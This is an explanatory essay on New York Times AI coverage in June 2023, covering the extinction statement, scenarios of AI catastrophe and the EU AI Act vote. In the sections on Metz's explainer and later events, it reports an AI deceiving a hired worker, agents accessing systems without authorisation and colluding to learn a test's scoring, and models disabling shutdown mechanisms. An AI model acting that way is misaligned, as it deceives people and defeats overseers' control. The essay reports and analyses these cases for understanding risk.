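# The New York Times on AI in June 2023, after the extinction statement

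## What was the extinction statement, and how did the Times report it?

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction. The heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed it, along with several hundred researchers and other public figures. The New York Times covered the statement the same day. In the month that followed, the paper explained how such a catastrophe might happen, reported a European Parliament vote on the European Union's AI law, and covered a plan for AI legislation from Chuck Schumer, who then led the Democratic majority in the US Senate.

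The warning came six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose and that drew more than 100 million users within three months. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text until it can predict how a passage is likely to continue. Cade Metz described a neural network in the Times as "a mathematical system that learns skills by analyzing data." The worry was about later systems, especially artificial general intelligence, or AGI, the usual name for a system that could match or outdo people across a wide range of tasks. Few people thought that the chatbots of 2023 could endanger humanity.

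Some of that worry was already public. In March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and it proposed seven policies, among them watermarks on AI output and liability for harm caused by AI. By May 5 it had 27,565 signatures, including Elon Musk's.

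On May 1 Metz reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google. Hinton, then 75, had worked on neural networks for half a century and had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. He had signed neither the pause letter nor a second warning, from 19 current and former leaders of an academic AI society, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned. He told Metz that part of him regretted his life's work. His most immediate fear was a flood of false pictures, video and text. He also worried about the effect on jobs and, in the longer term, about systems that learn unexpected behaviour from their data while people let them write and run their own code. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. "Obviously, I no longer think that," he said. Metz noted that many experts, including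 students and colleagues of Hinton's, call this danger hypothetical. Hinton soon added on Twitter that Google had acted responsibly, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*.

### A sentence of 22 words

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." In a short introduction, the organisers explain that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI. They wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, so that each worried expert would know about the others and know that the others knew.

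Kevin Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported for the Times that Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their fears only in private. CAIS first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the big labs, where some employees signed it. Roose counted more than 350 signatories, the most prominent being Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists executives from Microsoft and Google, people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, professors who study pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal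 signed. The third, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed, and CAIS noted that Meta's leaders were absent too.

Hendrycks deliberately kept the text short so that experts could sign together even if they disagreed about what might go wrong or how to prevent it. He told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The pause letter had included such a menu, and Roose observed that few people at the leading labs had signed it. The short text also attracted people on the other side of the debate, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. He had declined to sign the pause letter but signed this statement, as Worley (2023) noted with approval in *Statement on AI Risk*. The drawback is that the one-sentence statement leaves out nearly everything in dispute: how likely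 extinction is, when and how it might happen, and what anyone should do about it.

### Roose's story

The Times based its headline on the first half of the sentence, and Roose drew on the second half in his opening line, which described the threat as "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars".

Roose was struck that the warning came from the industry itself. Its leaders, he wrote, were in the "unusual position" of arguing that their own technology posed grave risks and needed tighter regulation, while many of them were "furiously racing to build" it faster than their competitors. He reported that Altman, who had asked a Senate panel for regulation two weeks earlier, favoured government licences for the makers of the largest models and, with two colleagues, had proposed an international safety body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Roose did not ask why the companies kept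 building the technology, and he quoted nobody who thought the warnings self-serving.

According to The New York Times' *Complaint* (2023), the newspaper's owner approached OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to raise concerns about intellectual property and explore a deal with commercial terms and technological guardrails, but they reached no resolution. The owner filed the complaint against both companies on December 27. Roose's story does not mention the approach, and he may well not have known about it. The case was still running in June 2026, the date of The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026).

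Roose gave sceptics one paragraph out of about twenty. He reported their view that AI was too immature to threaten humanity's existence and that biased and incorrect answers were the more immediate problem. He named none of them, and in the next paragraph he countered with the view that AI was improving so fast that AGI might not be far off. He mentioned LeCun, an obvious sceptic to interview, only as someone who had not signed the statement.

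Roose gave the doubters more support elsewhere in the article than in that paragraph, when he wrote that some people believe AI could disrupt whole societies within a few years, though researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how that would happen". This is clearly true of the statement, which at 22 words has no room for a mechanism, but it is less fair to the people who signed it. Bengio described several routes in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*: people might specify an AI's goal badly; an AI might adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing a goal that people gave it; and in the longer run something like evolutionary pressure might favour selfish systems. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, by Bova, reported that Hendrycks had emailed CBS a list of "numerous pathways" to large-scale harm, including AI-designed bioweapons.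 Roose's article included none of this, and gave no example of how AI might kill everyone. Metz took up that question in a Times explainer on June 10, and remarked that the public warnings about AI had been short on detail.

### Did the headline fit the sentence?

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who signed the statement, called the coverage surprising. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, a June 1 post on his blog, he quoted the Times's headline and a similar one from the BBC, and wrote, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as putting AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, which made it "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over".

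That reading is strained. According to the statement, mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority, and somebody who thinks AI poses no such risk has nothing to mitigate. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is about how much priority this work should get, and leaves open whether AI is as dangerous as a nuclear war. Schneier took it to mean that the danger from AI, of whatever kind, is about as great as that from a pandemic. His reading is understandable, because most pandemics would leave survivors, and so, probably, would a nuclear war, so a reader who starts from the examples will naturally think of catastrophes short of extinction. But that reader has to overlook the word "extinction". Schneier admitted as much, writing that he should have focused on that word and should learn not to sign group statements.

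The organisers meant extinction. CAIS put "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the heading of its press release, where Hendrycks also warned that "future AIs could pose a threat to human existence". If anything, the Times was more careful than CAIS, because "on scale with" compares the size of the risks, which the statement does not do. The Times headline is accurate, with two reservations. "Poses" can sound like a forecast, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly sign the statement. "Industry leaders" also leaves out the professors, who made up much of the list of signatories.

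Schneier's post is more useful as evidence about the signatures. He and Yudkowsky both signed, though only Yudkowsky expects extinction. The count of 350 therefore measures how many people wanted AI on the list of global dangers, but it is a poor guide to how many expected extinction.

Schneier also endorsed a reply to the statement from a philosopher and two computer scientists. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) focused on the words "global priority", arguing that global priorities should be the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. They supposed that most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. If so, they argued, more urgent dangers deserve more weight: the harm that existing systems already do, and the ways power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies could use them.

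### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics thought the warning itself did damage. In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it "a media stunt" to fix the attention of the media, the public and policymakers on science fiction. She thought it helped the companies by making their technology look more powerful than it was and by drawing attention away from the harm they were already doing, including polluted information, bias at scale, exploitative labour, surveillance and the theft of data and creative work. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Vice that the companies were steering the public away from questions about consent and the legality of their systems. Nature's editors made a similar objection that June, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential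 risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Bender was still making her case to the BBC in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

Part of this is a claim about motive, and it fits some signatories much better than others. Vice pointed out that a week before he signed, Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its AI law. Another signatory, a professor of pandemics, had no product to protect. The organisers also did not treat the two sets of dangers as rivals. CAIS said in its press release that it was "crucial" to deal with the harm that AI was already doing. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter even cited Bender, listing a paper she co-wrote on the dangers of language models first in its footnotes, as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

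On June 30, the Times published an opinion essay that made a different version of the objection. Evgeny Morozov's *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) started from the extinction statement and argued that the real risks of AGI "are political and won't be fixed by taming rebellious robots". Morozov criticized an outlook he called "A.G.I.-ism", the belief that AGI is inevitable and, once safe, good for everybody. He saw it as a new form of 1980s free-market ideology, with three biases. The first is that private firms do better than public bodies. Morozov expected AI companies to follow Uber, which offered cities cheap rides at its investors' expense and raised prices once people depended on them. The second is a preference for adapting to bad conditions over changing them, as when a firm rewarded Chicago commuters for avoiding rush hour although the city could have paid for more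 trains. The third is putting efficiency ahead of social concerns, so that an AI sent to "fix" a university would treat a history class with a handful of students as pointless.

Bender thinks the harm AI does today is being neglected, while Morozov thinks the alternatives to AGI are. He would rather have governments spend on libraries, scholarships and a "Manhattan Project for culture and education", arguing that institutions make people intelligent as much as genes do. His essay relies mostly on analogy, and its main target is the belief that AGI is inevitable and beneficial. The extinction statement doesn't express that belief, though several of its signatories hold some form of it. Morozov left open whether AGI might also be an existential threat.

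Bender's claim about effects is easier to test. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps, each of which could fail. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and the hype distracts from real harm. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. The paper also grants that executives who resist regulation and promise to police themselves could distract from present harms.

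Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the last step on the public. The two political scientists, from the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Three groups each saw five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate dangers such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years,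 and how large their impact would be.

The table gives the estimated effect of the existential headlines, with p-values in brackets, corrected for the testing of 69 hypotheses. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
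| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of catastrophe, although the effect was weaker when Study 3 repeated the question on a ten-point scale. Only one figure in the lower three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction crowded out other worries. That figure comes from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms lower. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and more within AI's power to cause, and immediate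 harms stayed their main concern even after they had read about extinction.

This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed amount of worry and that Roose's headline used some of it up. But participants answered straight after reading five headlines, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of such coverage. More importantly, Bender was talking about policymakers as well as the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators. A survey of newspaper readers cannot settle that, and the bills and proposals that legislators took up in June 2023 are a better place to look.

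## How did the Times say AI could destroy humanity, and how has its account held up?

The extinction statement did not say how AI could destroy humanity. Eleven days later, on June 10, 2023, Cade Metz tried to explain this in The New York Times' *How Could AI Destroy Humanity?* (2023). He wrote that the AI systems of the day could not destroy humanity, and that some of them "can barely add and subtract". But worried people expected that companies, governments or researchers would put powerful later systems in charge of everything from business to warfare. These systems would do things that nobody wanted, and if people tried to interfere, the systems might resist or copy themselves to keep running.

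The people and examples Metz drew on describe three different ways things could go wrong, though he presented them as one scenario. Keeping them separate matters because evidence for one is not always evidence for the others.

### Paper clips, money and the S&P 500

In a story that Metz called a metaphor, someone asks a machine to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paper clip factories. Nobody means any harm, but the goal leaves out everything else that people care about. Metz linked the story to the real world by imagining companies that connect AI systems to power grids, stock markets and weapons. Harmless versions of this failure had already happened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), a survey from the Center for AI Safety, describes a system that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play a boat-racing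 game. The system earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled one spot and kept hitting the same three targets, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and never finished the race.

Connor Leahy, the founder of an AI company called Conjecture, told Metz that if researchers, companies and criminals tell an AI system to "make some money", it could end up breaking into banks, or stirring up a revolution in a country where it holds oil futures. Including criminals changes the story, since they might not mind the damage, but the goal Leahy quoted is an ordinary one, and the harm still comes from the means. Metz left out the simpler case of a person who sets out to kill people. Somebody had already tried something like that, at least as a stunt. According to the Center for AI Safety, a developer used GPT-4 a month after its release to run an agent called ChaosGPT with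 the goal of "destroying humanity". It gathered material on nuclear weapons and wrote tweets to influence people, but it had no means of going further.

Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, described a slower process in which people hand over decisions bit by bit, until they can no more turn off the machine that runs society than they could shut down the S&P 500, the index of large American companies' share prices. Too many people depend on the stock market for anyone to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar future, in which groups of AIs start to behave in unintended ways only years or decades after people have come to rely on them. Aguirre's account is the easiest of the three to believe because it doesn't require a badly chosen goal or a machine that resists human control. It also stops furthest short of extinction, and Metz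 did not explain how people would die out after losing control of society.

### Why would a machine resist?

Metz went from systems that do unwanted things to systems that resist shutdown without explaining why a machine would try to keep running. A reader could reasonably conclude that people worried about AI expect computers to develop a fear of death.

The argument doesn't need that. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the missing premise in a footnote: a system will fail at its goal, whatever the goal is, if it doesn't last long enough or can't get the minimum resources it needs. Staying in operation therefore helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example, repeated by Hendrycks and colleagues, of a machine that is sent to fetch coffee and can't do it once somebody has switched it off.

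Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will press the off switch before the machine gets back. The coffee arrives half the time if the machine leaves the switch alone, and 95 per cent of the time if it disables the switch. A machine that ranks its options only by the chance of coffee will disable the switch. Its designers could reverse that choice with a penalty for touching the switch, provided it was worth more than 0.45 of a coffee. But the machine might also avoid interruption by hiding, persuading the person not to press the switch or running a copy of itself elsewhere, and the designers would have to anticipate those methods too. They would also need a bigger penalty if the prize were worth more than coffee.

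This argument is about what would be useful to a machine, so it holds only if the system plans ahead, can tell that a shutdown is coming, can prevent it, and gives too little weight to people's wish to switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a system has more reason to gather power when its task is ambitious and loosely supervised than when its task is simple. They call their premises "plausible but not certain", which seems about right.

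Metz also said little about how people would die, and nothing about engineered pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues put bioterrorism first among their dangers. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, and argue that AI assistants could greatly multiply both that number and the chance of a man-made pandemic. This assumes that a lack of skill is the main obstacle for would-be attackers, which is open to dispute. Still, readers in 2023 had just lived through a pandemic, and the extinction statement mentioned pandemics in its only sentence, so including the example would have made the scenario seem less like science fiction.

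### Were the warnings "light on details"?

Metz made that complaint about the public warnings, but more detail was easy to find. On the day the statement came out, the BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* listed four disaster scenarios from CAIS's website. People might turn AI into a weapon, for instance by using drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons. AI-generated misinformation might undermine collective decisions. A few people might gain control of AI and use it for surveillance and censorship. Or humanity might come to depend on machines, as in the film *Wall-E*. These scenarios are only outlines, and the chemical weapons are the only part that would obviously kill people.

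Yoshua Bengio, whom Metz interviewed, gave a fuller account in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised his case on the day of the statement. Bengio argues that brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then overtake people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far more than anyone can. Engineers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, so somebody could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals too. If its goals did not firmly include human well-being, it might do great harm to people who competed with it or stood in its way. For example, if someone asked it to fix climate change, it might design a virus that wipes out much of the population, because people are the main obstacle.

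Bengio also agrees with the objection that a rogue AI won't necessarily exist just because somebody could build one. But he says a person full of hatred might build one on purpose, and an army or a company might build one by accident while giving its systems more autonomy to beat a rival.

Bengio's argument is detailed, but it proves less than its length suggests. He defines a "potentially rogue" AI as one that could behave in catastrophically harmful ways. As he acknowledges, it more or less follows from this definition that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would be potentially rogue. The argument depends mainly on the earlier steps and on how soon anyone could carry them out.

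*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* came out later in June, too late for Metz to use. It sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations and rogue AIs. Metz's three stories belong mostly under rogue AIs and races, and he didn't cover accidents, such as a company leaking a dangerous model or letting thieves take it. The paper does support his complaint that the public warnings gave little detail. Hendrycks and colleagues write that there was "limited accessible information" on how AI catastrophes might happen, and that most of it was scattered across papers for narrow audiences. However, one of Metz's own interviewees had published several thousand words of detail the month before.

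These details show how a catastrophe could happen but give little indication of how likely one is, and Metz's experts disagreed about the likelihood. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told him that "hypothetical" was "such a polite way of phrasing what I think" of talk of existential risk. Metz gave no reason for this view, though he could easily have found one. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told the BBC that AI was nowhere near capable enough for such disasters. "Hypothetical" was a fair description in June 2023, when no step of the scenario had happened yet. But every danger is hypothetical until it happens, so the word does not help much in deciding which dangers to prepare for.

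Bengio agreed that no existing system came anywhere close to posing an existential risk. "But in one, two, five years?" he asked. "There is too much uncertainty." He was declining to make a prediction, so he wasn't proved wrong when two of the three dates passed without a catastrophe. Two weeks after those remarks, Bengio (2023), in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, wrote that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arise in just a few years, though it might take decades. A range that wide is hard to prove wrong, which is a fair criticism, but it may have been all that anyone knew. Bengio remained worried, and Witt (2025), in *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, a guest essay for the Times, recalled Bengio telling him in 2024 that he had trouble sleeping.

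### Does it matter where the idea came from?

Metz ended by tracing the warnings to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing in the early 2000s that AI could destroy humanity. Metz wrote that his posts "spawned a community of believers". This community, known as rationalists or effective altruists, became influential in universities, think tanks and the tech industry. Metz credited Yudkowsky with a key role in the creation of OpenAI and DeepMind, and described CAIS and the Future of Life Institute as closely tied to the movement.

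Most of this is accurate. Sam Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind get funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. But Metz conflated rationalists with effective altruists. Rationalists gathered around Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Effective altruism grew largely out of the work of Oxford philosophers and people who compared charities, and many of its members cared mostly about global poverty. The two groups overlap a good deal, especially on AI. The worry also predates Yudkowsky. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Metz's use of "Cassandras" for the worriers was odd, since the Cassandra of Greek myth was right but cursed not to be believed.

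The passage helps explain why people who fear AI keep building it, a question Roose's story on the statement had left open. Metz wrote that many in this community worked at OpenAI and DeepMind because they thought their understanding of the dangers put them in the best position to build the technology.

None of this can settle whether the warnings are true, and the merits of the coffee argument don't depend on who thought of it. But origins matter when the evidence is a list of names. If several hundred people signed a statement because they had all read the same few authors, their agreement is weaker evidence than several hundred separate judgements. That is a fair concern about staff at labs that recruited from the movement, but less so about the textbook authors on the Center for AI Safety's list, or about Hinton, who changed his mind late in his career. Bengio falls somewhere in between.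 He argues from premises that anyone can check, but he also relies on two decades of AI safety research, much of it from these same circles.

### What could the AI of 2023 do?

Metz looked for signs that AI could do any of this and concluded "not quite". His best evidence came from tests of GPT-4 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. OpenAI had given ARC early versions of the model to find out whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without human help.

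One test involved a Captcha, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Metz reported that a system had hired a human online to solve one, and that when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it lied and said it had a visual impairment. He gave this as an example of the unexpected behaviour that systems pick up from their data. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* confirms the exchange but leaves out most of the background, which appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI surprising its makers. The researchers suggested hiring a worker and supplied the account, and one of them passed the messages back and forth because GPT-4 could not browse the web, but the model came up with the lie itself. Metz was right about the deception, but he made the hiring sound much more independent than it was.

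He also wrote that researchers had given a system everything it needed to replicate itself, and that it had failed. This is correct, although OpenAI was more cautious about what the failure meant. ARC had tested early versions of the model and could not train them further for the task. OpenAI noted that the released model was better in some of the areas that had limited those versions, and that a reliable judgement would need more tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that a newer model also failed, with no successes in 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps.

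Metz's other example was AutoGPT, a program that gives a chatbot a goal such as "create a company" and lets it keep looking for ways to reach that goal. In theory it could write and run its own software, but Metz reported that such systems tended to get stuck in endless loops. Bengio had pointed to the same program in his essay because it showed how a chatbot with little or no agency could become a system that pursues goals.

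### What has happened since?

Metz wrote that these limits could eventually be fixed, and many soon were. The leading systems no longer struggle to add and subtract, and they now do research mathematics. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described the best systems as carrying out machine learning research projects that last several hours. The paper came from METR, a research group that was formerly ARC's testing team.

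In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from another research group spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack that lasted several days. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

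These agents were far more capable than AutoGPT, which got stuck in loops. Their behavior also supports part of the coffee argument, because they went after outside information that would help them do well on a test, without being told to and without permission.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes related behaviour in four cases where versions of its model Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection live. The models were therefore to some extent doing what the testers had asked, and they had been given reason to think the targets were imaginary. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that the systems were real and carried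 on recklessly. Its earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) had blamed poor operational security, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task, as in the paper clip story but on a very small scale.

Anthropic's assessment calls for some caution, both because the company was judging its own product and because of how it searched for incidents. Its first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude itself review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case as serious, and no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. The assessment leaves out a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test.

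As the people Metz interviewed feared, AI systems have become more capable and autonomous, and some have acted without authorisation. It is less clear that any has a lasting drive to survive, and the closest evidence comes from staged tests. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, in some cases after being told not to interfere with it. The coffee argument predicts this behaviour, but the result doesn't establish a lasting drive, because the models still had a task to finish. Researchers would need to see the same system avoid shutdown across many situations, including some where it had nothing left to do.

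None of Metz's three stories has happened in full, either. That alone is not very reassuring, because nobody would survive a full paper clip disaster to report it. The fact that people could still step in, investigate and change how they ran their tests in these cases is more reassuring. But they have to notice a problem first, and Anthropic did not find the fourth of its incidents, which happened in January 2026, until August.

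## What did the European Parliament vote for on June 14, and did it concern extinction?

Four days after the Times published Metz's explainer, the European Parliament approved its version of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Satariano (2023) covered the vote for the Times in *Europeans Take a Major Step Toward Regulating A.I*, leading with two provisions. The bill would "severely curtail" facial recognition and require the makers of chatbots such as ChatGPT to disclose more about the data used to build them. The Times printed the story on the first page of Section B the next day. In an online subheading, it called the draft "the world's most far-reaching attempt" to address AI's potential harms.

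That claim was fair if "far-reaching" means broad. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Europeans Take a Major Step Toward Regulating AI* (2023), Satariano compared the bill with policy ideas from the White House and draft Chinese rules that would subject chatbots to the country's censorship. The EU bill covered many more uses of AI, from police cameras to exam software, but it mostly didn't address the danger in the extinction statement.

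### A draft law, but not yet a law

Parliament adopted a negotiating position on June 14. Satariano wrote that it "passed a draft law", which could suggest to a hurried reader that the EU now had a law on AI, but he explained that the vote was "one step in a longer process". Two other reports were less careful. WHYY's *How Europe is leading the world in the push to regulate AI*, an Associated Press report, said lawmakers had signed off on the rules, and a Time article a few days later called Parliament's version the "final text".

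In the EU, the European Commission drafts a law, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national governments must then agree on the same wording. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, as Madiega (2023) explained to members before the vote in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*. The Council settled its own version in late 2022. On June 14, 2023, the Parliament adopted its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members who steered the bill, then asked to send it back to committee for negotiations, according to the Parliament's minutes. Talks with the Council and Commission began that evening, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and Parliament approved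 the final text in March 2024. The law entered into force that August, though most of its duties were due to start later.

The timing also shows that the extinction statement didn't produce the bill. Two parliamentary committees endorsed the draft on May 11, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release already mentioned special rules for "foundation models like GPT". CAIS published its statement 19 days later. ChatGPT better explains the late additions, since Tudorache told Parliament that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm".

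### What the bill would have done

The bill sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It would ban the worst uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Makers of systems for high-risk uses, such as software that watches students for cheating during exams, would have to assess the risks and meet other requirements. A third group would only have to be open with people, for example by telling them when a video was a deepfake. Everything else, such as spam filters, could continue much as before.

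Satariano compared the risk assessments to the drug approval process. The comparison makes the bill sound stricter than it was. A regulator must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, but the makers of most high-risk AI systems could do the required checks themselves.

Foundation models did not fit this scheme, because a model like GPT-4 has no single use. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, Parliament defined them as models "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many tasks, and gave their makers separate duties. Article 28b of its position would require these makers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to label AI-generated content, guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Satariano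 reported that publishers supported the copyright summary and that developers called it technically infeasible. The Times's owner had a stake in that dispute, since it had raised intellectual property concerns with OpenAI two months earlier.

Article 28b also required "corrigibility", alongside qualities such as performance and cybersecurity. In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, which the coffee-fetching machine would not do. Parliament may have meant something more ordinary, such as being able to fix faults. Still, this requirement was the closest the foundation-model duties came to addressing the fears Metz had described.

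### Where was extinction?

The European Parliament's adopted text, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), does not mention extinction in its recitals (explanatory paragraphs before the articles) on the law's purpose, scope and bans. Parliament widened the stated aims to include protecting democracy, the rule of law and the environment as well as health, safety and fundamental rights. It also specified that harm could be "physical, psychological, societal or economic". Human extinction would count as physical harm, but nothing in these recitals suggests that lawmakers had it in mind.

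Two of the recitals come closer to the subject of loss of control. One describes the law as a response to risks from "delegating control to AI systems", particularly systems that can change after people start using them. That sounds like Aguirre's worry about a society that hands over its decisions bit by bit, although the recital then covers accountability and systems that are hard to understand. The other recital states that a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose. The paper clip story is about such a difference, but the sentence in the recital only helps to define an AI system.

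The bill also left out some settings where a catastrophe might begin. It did not cover AI developed or used only for military purposes, or systems built solely for scientific research. Metz's scenario included AI in charge of weapons, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were taking part in a company's own test. A law written mainly for products on the market is poorly suited to either case.

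More than 50 members spoke in the debate on June 13, and five of them brought up extinction or loss of control, according to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Brando Benifei, who steered the bill with Tudorache, raised the subject to set it aside. He noted that alarms about extinction often came from the big technology companies themselves, and said Europe had been working on existing risks, not future ones. Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative, cited an open letter from AI researchers and said Europe could not risk losing control of its civilisation. Francesca Donato, an Italian independent, said the bill still left doubts about AI developing out of control.

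Alexandra Geese, a German Green, said that half of AI researchers in a 2022 survey saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing human extinction, and asked who would board a plane with those odds of crashing. A guest essay in the Times had opened with the same comparison in March. But Geese used it to argue for safety rules in general, and the danger she then described was a flood of disinformation.

Barry Andrews, an Irish liberal, repeated Hinton's warning of an existential threat, then argued that the law should focus on "the intended use of the technology and not on the technology itself". This makes sense for hiring software, where the same program may be harmless in one office and discriminatory in another. It makes much less sense for an existential threat, because a machine intended only to make paper clips could still pose one.

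Members argued far more about facial recognition, and Parliament kept the ban on live systems. The centre-right European People's Party had wanted police to be able to use them in a few cases, such as finding missing children or preventing terrorist attacks. Jeroen Lenaers said that most abducted children who are killed die within three hours. Patrick Breyer, a German member who sat with the Greens, answered that such mass surveillance had never found a terrorist and had led to countless arrests of innocent people.

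Benifei was blunter three weeks later. In *EU’s new A.I. regulation looks past ‘existential risks’* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023), Vanham asked him whether he shared Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei said that existential risks should be neither underestimated nor "over-debated". When Vanham pressed him, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He did not welcome the debate if it distracted from the problems consumers faced. Emily Bender had the same complaint.

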